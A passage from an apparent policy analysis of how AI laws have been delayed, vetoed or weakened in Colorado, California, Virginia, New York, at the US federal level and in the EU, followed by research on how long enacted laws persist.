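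Consumer groups reply that companies used the time to remove protections. EPIC objects to the loss of the duty of care, the risk-management programs, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. Titone blamed the failure of the 2025 deal on tech companies that "didn't want to be responsible for the products that they make".

Legislators probably used the delay to fix some unworkable rules, such as the longest disclosures. But that does not explain why the new act has no duty to prevent discrimination, since they could have reduced the paperwork and kept the duty. No one found out what compliance with the old act would have cost, because its duties never took effect.

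Business groups have continued to ask for more time. In October 2026 Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued that duties under the attorney general's rules should begin at least twelve months after he publishes the final version. Tech and banking groups made similar complaints about the timetable at a hearing on October 26, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The business groups have a reasonable case, since the final rules may appear only shortly before companies must follow them. EPIC and two other groups think the draft is too weak and would let deployers evade responsibility.

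Weiser's draft keeps the January date, but in a cover letter his department promises to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw notes that this promise does not bind future decisions. Term limits also require Weiser and Polis to leave office in January 2027, so within weeks of the act taking effect, a new attorney general will decide how strictly to enforce it.

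The court may delay enforcement further. According to LawFuel, the April suspension also covers the new act. It lasts until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The company can file that request within 28 days of the final rules. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the suspension was still in place in October. Companies may therefore have legal duties on January 1 that the state cannot yet enforce.

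### Vetoes in California and Virginia

Opponents of Colorado's AI law needed several attempts to change it after the governor signed it, whereas a single veto stopped California's Senate Bill 1047. The California bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have had to write safety protocols, hire independent auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

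Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message he argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data.

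Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so his objection to size thresholds cannot have been decisive. The bigger difference from the vetoed bill is that SB 53 relies on disclosure and incident reports. It does not require audits or a shutdown capability, or ban the release of dangerous models.

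California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, three months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. The legislature did not meet in between, so opponents had no chance to postpone it. Opponents of Colorado's AI act had three legislative sessions before it was due to take effect.

Virginia's House Bill 2094 resembled Colorado's 2024 act and would have regulated high-risk AI in areas such as hiring and lending from July 2026. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24, 2025. He said its rigid framework would cost the state jobs and investment and burden small firms and startups most. He also argued that existing laws already covered discrimination, privacy and the use of data. The bill had passed narrowly, and its supporters were far short of the two-thirds of each house needed to override the veto.

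Virginia does not let governors serve consecutive terms, and in January 2026 Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, replaced Youngkin, who had blocked the bill. But by then Colorado was rewriting the law that the bill resembled. According to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (Levy, 2026), state legislators had generally moved away from broad bills on AI bias after governors vetoed or derailed them, and were returning with more targeted ones. After the veto threat of 2024, for example, Connecticut now has a narrower AI law that requires employers to disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs. Those duties began in October 2026, according to Mills.

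The calendar caused neither veto. Governors must act on bills by a fixed date, but more time would not have changed Youngkin's mind about regulating high-risk AI. Virginia's constitution let him return the bill with amendments for legislators to consider at a short session in April, but he vetoed it instead.

Timing may have mattered more in California. SB 1047 reached Newsom after the final adjournment of a two-year session, so he could not send it back for changes, and its supporters had to start again with a new bill. If the legislature had passed it in the spring, they might have negotiated something like SB 53 a year earlier. But Newsom would still have had to want a law, and he objected mainly to what the bill required.

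### New York's signing deadline

New York's governor can bargain over a bill after it passes. Legislators often send bills to the governor months after voting on them, and the governor may agree to sign one if they promise to pass changes, called chapter amendments, the following year.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It required the largest developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents, and barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, wanted the bill to follow California's SB 53 much more closely. She and the sponsors negotiated until December, when she signed it in return for amendments.

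The amended act drops the ban on release and cuts the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents, and creates an AI office in the state's financial regulator. The act's duties begin on January 1, 2027.

The year-end deadline helped both sides, because the sponsors had to accept a weaker act or risk losing everything, and Hochul would have had to defend an outright veto in public. The terms depended on what she was willing to sign, so here too the deadline explains the timing better than the content. New York got its law in the year the first version passed, while California needed another year after a veto to enact similar duties.

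### The federal order against state AI laws

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025 because the administration did not want to keep waiting for Congress to override state AI laws, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026). State laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress overrides them, as ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) explains. The order therefore tells federal agencies to put pressure on states in several ways:

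- The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws and try to withhold some federal broadband money from the states that have them.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
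- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, must explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

The order singled out Colorado's 2024 act as an example, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). Federal officials made their first court challenge against that act, by joining xAI's suit. The Justice Department (2026) objected that the act banned discriminatory algorithms but made an exception for those designed to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination". Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the department's announcement did not mention the task force. The Commerce Department's list was due on March 11 but was still unpublished when the Justice Department joined the suit six weeks later.

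The FTC was also late in responding to Colorado's 2024 act. On July 1, seven weeks after Polis signed the act's replacement, the commission proposed a policy statement that still used the act as its example (FTC, 2026). Under the statement, federal rules on deception would override state laws like Colorado's if the two conflicted. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) reported that some observers had assumed the commission would drop the idea once Colorado changed its law. EPIC (2026) argued that the FTC has no authority to override state laws and had not shown that obeying them deceives anyone. In *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns*, Miller and Whitford (2026) reported that even some supporters of preemption doubted the statement would work.

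In August the Justice Department cited the order again, in support of another xAI lawsuit, this one against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. The department argued that the ban was broader than federal law and could cover an artificial image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. Minnesota's legislators had passed the ban almost unanimously, and it took effect on August 1 as planned, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

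New York could be another target. In a letter, two members of Congress added the state's RAISE Act to the list of laws they object to and called New York a "de facto national regulator", according to S&P Global. The Justice Department created a new AI task force in November 2026, but its job is to coordinate cases about the misuse of AI and work with the White House's Super Intelligence Force (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

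Trump's order has not stopped states from legislating. Levy found in June 2026 that they were increasingly regulating AI, including how chatbots interact with children and what developers must do to prevent catastrophes. The threat of lawsuits or lost broadband money may have kept legislators from introducing some bills, though this is hard to measure. But governors had begun forcing legislators to accept narrower laws well before Trump signed the order, and they could do so without winning a court case.

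## Has the European Union's AI Act been harder to undo?

The European Union's AI Act applies in 27 countries and covers far more than any American state law on AI. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems in areas like hiring, education and policing. It also sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Act came into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties were to begin in stages over the next three years. In July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them by 16 months.

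### Why an EU regulation should last

The AI Act is an EU regulation, which applies directly in every member state, so a national government cannot repeal it at home. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a change. The European Parliament, which voters elect every five years, and the Council, where ministers from the national governments vote, must both approve it. The Council normally needs a qualified majority of at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

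An opponent of the Act would therefore need a willing Commission, a majority in Parliament and at least 15 governments at the same time. No single election can provide all of these, because national elections fall in different years and change the Council's membership a few governments at a time. By contrast, a new president ended Biden's reporting rules by signing a single document.

This process protects laws much better than it protects proposals. The Commission can withdraw a proposal that Parliament and the Council have not yet adopted, and they cannot pass it without the Commission.

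### The election deadline of June 2024

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Negotiators for Parliament and the member governments agreed on a text in December 2023, six months before the European elections of June 6–9, 2024. Parliament approved it on March 13 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Lawyers and translators were still checking the text, so Parliament planned to adopt their corrections through a shorter procedure before the term ended. The Act appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, on July 12, three days before the old Parliament's term formally expired.

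Missing the election deadline would probably not have killed the Act, although everyone involved treated it as a deadline. *Unfinished business from the ninth term* (Grošek, 2024) explains that files on which Parliament has not taken a final decision lapse after the last sitting before an election, unless the Conference of Presidents decides to resume them. The Conference consists of Parliament's president and the leaders of its political groups. After the 2019 election, it resumed 37 ordinary legislative files that had not yet had a first vote in the full Parliament. Another 83 had already had that vote and were waiting for the next stage. Parliament asked the Commission to withdraw only 12 proposals.

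So the Act was fairly safe from lapsing once Parliament had voted in March, and an earlier failure would more likely have delayed it than ended it. The main danger was that a new Parliament, with more members on the right, and a new Commission would have reopened negotiations.

### The liability proposal that missed the election

The AI Liability Directive, proposed by the Commission in September 2022, suggests what might have happened to the AI Act if it had been delayed. A directive sets goals that each member state must write into its own law. The proposal would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, by letting courts presume in some cases that an AI system had caused the damage unless the defendant proved otherwise. It would also have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, legislators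 suspended work on the proposal until they had finished the AI Act.

The proposal survived the election. In a November 2024 letter to the Council, *Unfinished business* (Metsola, 2024), Parliament's president listed it among the files on which work should resume. Three months later the Commission announced it would probably withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticized European AI rules at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but adds that the proposal was already in trouble.

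Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, argued that the AI Liability Directive would have produced different rules in different countries, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). This is a weak argument for having no directive, which leaves liability to 27 national legal systems.

Few people with power tried to save the proposal. Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on it, had planned a final vote for February 2026. But in May 2025 Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. The news service MLex reported that the center-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group, would not challenge the withdrawal. The Commission approved the withdrawal that July, according to its *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025), and made it official in October.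 A parliamentary committee also voted overwhelmingly against suing the Commission, and MLex thought that vote had probably ended the proposal for good.

No deadline forced the Commission to act. Ursula von der Leyen had also been its president when it made the proposal, but her priorities and those of many governments had changed. Being late may still have hurt the directive. Parliament voted on a companion proposal on defective products before the election, and it became law in October 2024. If legislators had worked on the liability directive alongside the AI Act, they would have debated it in a friendlier political climate.

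### From "no pause" to a delay

By the middle of 2025, the AI Act was under similar pressure. A group of companies calling itself the EU AI Champions asked for a two-year "clock-stop" before key duties began, according to TechRepublic's *EU Will Not Delay AI Act By Two Years*. Andrews reported in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that some member states and the Commission's technology chief had also supported a delay at a meeting of ministers.

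The Commission publicly refused to pause the Act. On July 4, spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters, "There is no grace period. There is no pause," and said this included the high-risk duties due in August 2026 (Foo, 2025, *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*). In September another official, Yvo Volman, told members of Parliament that an "overall moratorium" was not under consideration (Euronews, 2025, *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*). Less than two months later, on November 19, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties.

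Volman's statement remained literally true, because the Commission did not propose to suspend the whole Act. The duties on general-purpose models had begun on August 2, 2025, as planned, even though the code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with those duties, was late. The Commission received the final version only on July 10, according to King & Spalding (2025).

The amendment's preamble gives two main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. Technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply, were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Both problems were real, but the delay was also part of a much wider campaign to reduce regulation. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* traces that campaign to October 2024, when the heads of government asked for a response to two reports on Europe's weak economic performance. The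 next month they called for a "simplification revolution". Since February 2025 the Commission has proposed ten "omnibus" packages, each amending several laws, on subjects from farming to defense. The Commission would probably have reopened the AI Act in some form even if the standards had arrived on time.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The final text is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The table shows its effect on the Act's main dates.

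| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
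| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on "nudification" and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | Not in the Act | December 2, 2026 |

The Commission first proposed starting the high-risk duties some months after it confirmed that standards were ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. Parliament and the Council replaced this with fixed dates. Companies can plan around these more easily, and the Commission cannot bring the duties forward if the standards are ready early.

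The amendment also weakened some duties. Companies that supply or use AI once had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. They must now "take measures to support" that understanding, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The original duty had applied since February 2025, so *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendment, is wrong to conclude that nothing already in force was rolled back.

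Other changes narrow the high-risk category. An AI component whose only purpose is to improve convenience or performance no longer counts as performing a safety function, although it can still be high-risk if its failure would endanger people. Most of the Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent ones into the separate law on machinery, to apply by August 2, 2028. It must also decide by August 2027 which of the Act's requirements it can limit for other products because product safety law already gives equal protection. Some future reductions will not need a new law, because the Commission can make them through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a set period.

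The postponement also allows more systems to stay exempt indefinitely. High-risk systems that are on the market before the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the amendment moved this cutoff along with the start dates. A company can launch a hiring tool in early 2027 and sell it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Under the original timetable, the same tool would have had to comply from the start. Many systems will eventually lose the exemption because AI products change often, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

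### What stayed, and what became stricter

Most of the Act's structure survived. It still includes the original bans on practices such as social scoring and the untargeted collection of facial images to build recognition databases. The Act also retains nearly all the requirements for high-risk systems, including risk assessment, record-keeping and human oversight, although most companies do not yet have to meet them.

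Developers of general-purpose models must still publish summaries of their training data and follow EU copyright law. Those whose models could pose systemic risks must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The amendment barely changed these rules, which are the European rules closest to the reporting duty that the United States ended in January 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026, as planned.

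The amendment gave more power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office now also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some areas, such as law enforcement and banking. The office can demand information, inspect companies and fine them. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover to make the company cooperate.

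The new ban on nudification covers tools that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. Parliament pushed for the ban after users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, created thousands of nude images of real people, including children. A developer can break the rule without intending this use if such images are a foreseeable result and it has not taken reasonable precautions. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), little more than four months after it became law.

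### How fast it passed and who backed it

The amendment took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, whereas the original Act took more than three years. The European Parliament agreed its negotiating position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* release that month. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators had hoped to finish in late April but were still arguing over which product rules should apply. They reached a deal on May 7, which Parliament approved on June 16 and the Council on June 29. The Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows that officials submitted it as an "A" item, which ministers normally approve without debate.

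The original start date explains much of this speed. Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on digital omnibus gets green light* reported that finishing before August 2 was a priority for both Parliament and the Council. If they had missed that date, companies would have had to comply without the standards, and some countries would not yet have had the authorities to oversee them.

That deadline also helped the Act's defenders. The high-risk duties would begin automatically unless lawmakers agreed on a change, so those who wanted a delay had to offer something in return. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* release on the final vote, Michael McNamara, one of the two members who led the work in Parliament, told colleagues that Parliament had "fought for the ban" on nudification and had accepted only a limited change on machinery.

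That vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* shows that nearly every EPP member who voted was in favor, as were 88% of the Socialists and Democrats, 84% of the liberal Renew group and 76% of the Greens. Most of the opposition came from The Left, where 31 of 41 voted against. The Greens had joined The Left in complaining that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act, but they wanted the nudification ban.

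The abstentions came mainly from the right, and for the opposite reason, so most were not votes to protect the original Act. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that Piotr Müller, of the European Conservatives and Reformists, said the text did too little to simplify the rules. Müller's group had wanted the Act to exempt the development and testing of AI before it goes on sale, Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules*.

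### Late national authorities

The Act depends on national governments for much of its enforcement. They were supposed to name their authorities by August 2, 2025, but many missed the deadline. Germany's governing coalition had collapsed in November 2024, which led to an early election in February 2025, and the new government didn't publish a draft of its implementing law until September.

The early election delayed Germany by some months, but it cannot explain why so many other countries were late. According to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), 81 members of the European Parliament warned in late November 2026, nearly sixteen months after the deadline, that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the nudification ban. None of the three had held a national parliamentary election since 2024. Their governments had plenty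 of time to name an authority but did not make it a priority.

By failing to set up the authorities, governments therefore helped create one of the reasons the preamble gives for postponing the Act. They then voted for the delay in the Council. None of them needed to oppose the Act openly. An EU regulation may be very hard to repeal, but a single national government can weaken it at home by failing to implement it.

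The wider powers of the AI Office partly make up for this. The office should now oversee chatbots such as Grok, whose developer also built the underlying model. National authorities would normally handle a small nudification app that runs on another company's model, so a victim in a country without such an authority may have nobody to complain to.

### Did the core hold, or did phased dates make retreat easy?

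The two members who steered the amendment through Parliament described it differently. Arba Kokalari, of the EPP, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". McNamara, of Renew, said they had extended some timelines "while preserving the AI Act's architecture". National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) is closer to McNamara's view and warns companies against seeing the amendment as a broad pause.

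McNamara's reading fits most of the text. Colorado's legislators also postponed their AI act, but then replaced it with a much weaker one. The EU has kept its high-risk requirements largely intact, added two bans and strengthened its central enforcer. The need for broad agreement probably helped, because the groups that wanted much deeper cuts could not get them into a text that also needed votes from the Socialists and the Greens.

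Yet what changed also supports Kokalari. Legislators barely changed the original bans and the duties on general-purpose models, which were in force by November 2025. They postponed the high-risk duties, which were not yet in force, so, as in Colorado, nobody had yet used the rights that a delay would put off.

But the duties also differ in whom they affect. Only a few companies develop the largest general-purpose models, and most are American. High-risk duties fall on manufacturers, banks and employers in every member state, and these businesses have far more influence over European governments. Legislators weakened the duty on staff training, which covered nearly every business that used AI, even though it was already in force. The number of local companies a rule affects may therefore matter at least as much as whether it has taken effect.

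The AI Act's phased dates made a delay easier to ask for, but legislators voted for it mainly because of concerns about competitiveness. The Act's many safeguards against repeal did little to prevent the delay, because they work best when one institution disagrees with the others. In 2026 the Commission, the national governments and the main groups in Parliament all wanted a delay, and many of them had supported the original Act.

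A second delay is possible. Under the amendment, the Commission is supposed to have standards and guidance ready on time, but the duties would begin on the fixed dates even if that material were late, so companies could make the same case for delay again in 2027. The EPP and the three groups to its right hold 377 of Parliament's 718 occupied seats, going by the June vote, and together they passed cuts to corporate sustainability rules in November 2025. With a proposal from the Commission and enough support in the Council, they could loosen the AI Act without votes from the center or left. The next European election is not due until June 2029.

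## How long do laws last once they are enacted, and why?

A legislature can usually repeal what an earlier one enacted, and it can also retreat from its own laws, as the EU did in 2026. People therefore have reason to believe a promise about future policy only if lawmakers would have something to lose by breaking it. Many laws still last a long time. In American states, policies that voters narrowly approved have often stayed in force for decades. Laws that attract a lot of attention have been less likely to last, and AI laws may be among them.

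### Why promises about future policy are hard to believe

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with an example about flooding. Suppose a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain and announces that it will never pay for dams or levees there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But once there are houses on the plain, protecting them becomes the best policy, even for a government that never wanted them there. People foresee this and build, and the government then protects their houses. Patents raise a similar problem. The promise of a temporary monopoly encourages inventors, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if everyone could copy it.

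In the simplest version of their model, a government chooses policies π₁ and π₂ for two periods, and citizens respond with decisions x₁ and x₂. S measures how well society does overall. By the second period citizens have already made decision x₁, so the government takes it as fixed and chooses π₂ to satisfy

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

But citizens chose x₁ partly by guessing what π₂ would be. A plan made in advance would take this into account, which adds another term to the left-hand side:

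∂x₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁).

The extra term is zero only if expectations about π₂ do not affect what people do in the first period, or if those actions do not affect S. Otherwise, a government that always does what looks best at the time does worse than one that can commit itself. The scientific background to Kydland and Prescott's 2004 Nobel Prize calls this a time consistency problem.

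In this model, the government's goals never change. Elections add a second difficulty, because the next government may have different goals. Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004) tested whether competition for votes pulls members of the US House toward the center in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* They found that it has little effect, and that voters mostly just choose between the candidates' own policies. A new member is therefore likely to bring new policies, whatever the previous member promised.

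Companies consider how long a law is likely to last when they decide how much to spend on complying with it. The political scientists Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan argue in a project summary on Grantome that rational people will not invest in complying with a law they expect Congress to rescind or revise. An AI developer that expects the next government to drop an audit requirement has little reason to build a permanent audit team. If most developers think this way, few will have an investment to lose when the requirement comes up for repeal.

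Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should follow fixed rules. But they also noted that nothing makes future policymakers consider how expectations about their choices affect people today. A legislature can repeal a rule like any other law, so a rule helps only if it is hard to repeal.

### How the winners protect their laws

The simplest way to protect a law is to require many people to agree to any change. Suppose an AI law can have any strictness from 0 (no law) to 10, and the House, the Senate and the president must all agree on it. The House wants a 2, the Senate a 5 and the president an 8, and each prefers whichever option is closest to its own choice. The House will accept a law at 3 but reject one at 5, because 5 is further from 2 than 0 is.

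Once the law at 3 is in force, the same obstacles that kept it weak, and could easily have prevented it, keep it in place. The House will block anything stricter, and the Senate and the president will block anything weaker. If voters then elect a president who wants no AI law, the Senate can still block repeal. The law is in danger only if the Senate also comes to prefer something below 3.

Legislators can also protect a law by how they design the agency that carries it out. Many political scientists explain government institutions as deals that benefit everyone involved. Moe (2005), in *Power and Political Institutions*, objects that this explanation fits markets better than politics. People can refuse a business deal that would hurt them, but those who lose a vote must obey the result or leave the country. A majority can therefore impose an agency designed in its own favor.

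The majority may lose power at the next election, and its opponents could then take over the same agency. To guard against this, legislators can write detailed procedures that limit what future officials can do, even if the agency then works less well. Moe concluded in a 1989 chapter, quoted in Wikisum's reading notes *Moe*, that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." A party that expects to lose office soon has the most reason to accept a less effective agency.

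Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast described this use of procedure in articles from 1987 and 1989. In their account, legislators and allied interest groups agree on rules that steer an agency toward the results they want. For example, a law could require an AI regulator to consult outside safety researchers before relaxing a test. This would give those researchers a say under any later government. Moe accepts much of this account but, according to Wikisum, complains that it leaves out the losing side, which has the rules forced on it. The losers then have a reason to attack the agency when they return to power.

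### What happened to policies that barely passed

It is hard to tell how much difference passing a law makes, because a popular policy might have been adopted later anyway. To address this, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff compared policies that narrowly won referendums in US states with policies that narrowly lost. His abstract, posted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), describes more than 800 state policies put to close votes since 1900. The main comparison used votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Chance largely decides votes that close, so the winning and losing policies should otherwise be much alike.

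Passing a referendum raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Many losing policies passed in the first years or decades after their defeat, but then the rate leveled off.

Freitas-Groff thinks policies last mainly because people stop paying attention to them. Interest in a policy peaks around the vote and then falls, so supporters of a defeated policy stop pushing for it and opponents of a successful one stop fighting it, even if no one has changed their mind. This means bad policies last for the same reason as good ones, and many laws stay in force regardless of what voters now want.

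Persistence was similar across policy topics, and policies with large effects on state budgets lasted about as well as those with small ones. But policies were less persistent if they directly affected many people or had received a lot of news coverage before the campaign. Freitas-Groff found a broadly similar pattern in smaller samples of laws made by legislatures. Failed proposals in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, much as California enacted SB 53 a year after Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047.

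The study's results look more reassuring than they are, for two reasons. The 100-year figure can only come from votes held before the mid-1920s, when state governments did much less. Freitas-Groff also counted a policy as surviving if some version of it was in place. By that standard, Colorado's 2024 AI act might count as surviving, even though a much weaker law replaced it.

### When Congress repeals or amends its laws

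Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, searched newspapers and reference books for major repeals by Congress from 1877 to 2012. Their full article, *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, counts 89, or about two every three years. To find out what made repeal more likely, they used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment.

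Repeal was more likely when voters had removed the coalition that passed the law, and less likely when the House and Senate were far apart politically. The biggest risk came from a united party returning to power after a long time in the minority, as Republicans did in 1995. The model predicts that a one-standard-deviation increase in their unity would have raised the probability of repeal by 208%, roughly tripling it. Over the next few years they repealed several major laws, including the provisions of the Glass-Steagall Act that separated commercial and investment banking. Greater unity did not change the risk of repeal when a party had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade.

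Federal programs are also vulnerable to changes in Congress. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) followed domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003 and found that their survival and size depended strongly on how the party balance in Congress had changed since the programs began.

Congress can also keep a law but change what it does. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied how long major laws lasted before Congress amended them. Laws passed under divided government or by politically diverse coalitions were amended sooner. They argue that a strong, united coalition can write the law it wants and protect it from later changes. By contrast, Thrower found that executive orders issued under divided government last longer.

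This finding complicates the argument by the sponsors of the Great American AI Act that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it. A law full of compromises leaves both sides with provisions they want to change later. However, Maltzman and Shipan count amendments that strengthen a law as well as those that weaken it. A bipartisan law could also be safer from outright repeal, even if Congress amends it more often.

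*Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) examines the three biggest campaigns since 1900 to repeal domestic policy measures. The campaigns targeted Prohibition, which banned the production, transport and sale of alcohol; Section 14b of the Taft–Hartley Act, which lets states pass "right-to-work" laws barring contracts that require workers to join or pay a union; and the Affordable Care Act (ACA), which expanded health insurance.

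| Measure | Who passed it | Who wanted repeal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition, ratified 1919 | Members of both parties | Democrats by 1932 | Repealed in 1933 |
| Taft–Hartley Act, section 14b, 1947 | Republicans and most House Democrats | Democrats, in platforms until 1980 | Still in force |
| Affordable Care Act, 2010 | Democrats | Republicans | Repeal failed in 2017 |

Prohibition was repealed even though both parties had supported it, while the ACA has survived without bipartisan support. Timing helped the ACA. Democrats passed it in 2010, when they controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency, and they lost the House in that year's election. As in the earlier example, divided government then kept the united majority's policy in place. By the time Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency in 2017, the law had been operating for years.

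The measures also differed in how much choice they left to the states. Prohibition applied everywhere, including big cities where many people opposed it, and its opponents had argued in Congress that it would be impossible to enforce. Section 14b lets each state decide, and 26 had right-to-work laws in 2023. If leaving states a choice helps a federal law survive, a federal AI law that overrides state laws could provoke more lasting opposition. Three cases are too few to be confident of this, and so far AI has not divided the country along the same lines. Republican governors, for example, were among the strongest opponents of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws.

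Mayhew and Yan conclude that an act of Congress "can be just a first draft." A law that officials ignore may be even less than that. Mayhew and Yan mention the Fifteenth Amendment, which banned racial discrimination in voting but went unenforced for generations. It was never repealed, so counting only repeals would make it look like a complete success.

### Do laws create their own defenders?

Political scientists call the way a policy changes the politics around it *policy feedback*. People who receive a benefit usually fight to keep it. Companies that have paid to comply may prefer to keep a rule that their new competitors must also follow. *Crisis of Public Utility Deregulation and the Unrecognized Welfare State* argues that policies with more broadly defined beneficiaries attract broader support when circumstances change.

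The ACA looks like an example. In surveys from 2010 and 2011, majorities in 35 states disapproved of it. By February 2024, 40 states and the District of Columbia had adopted its expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. The federal government pays most of the cost, so adopting it does not prove that a state's politicians like the law. But a state that depends on the money has a strong reason to oppose repeal.

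Freitas-Groff, by contrast, found no evidence that policies build their own support over time, or that people change their minds once a policy is in force. The two accounts probably describe different kinds of law. Most state policies need few defenders because hardly anyone challenges them, while feedback matters for the few laws, like the ACA, that opponents keep trying to repeal.

AI safety rules are unlikely to benefit much from policy feedback, in which the people a law helps go on to defend it. Their costs fall on a few large developers, as with Biden's reporting duty. They benefit the public by preventing accidents, but nobody can tell whether a rule saved them from one. Rules against harms with identifiable victims, such as bans on nudification apps, are more likely to attract defenders.

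Legislators could also deliberately create defenders for a law. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside assessors, who would earn their living from the law and so have a strong interest in keeping it. That would make the act harder to repeal, but it would give the assessors a reason to defend requirements that no longer made anyone safer.

### A worked example

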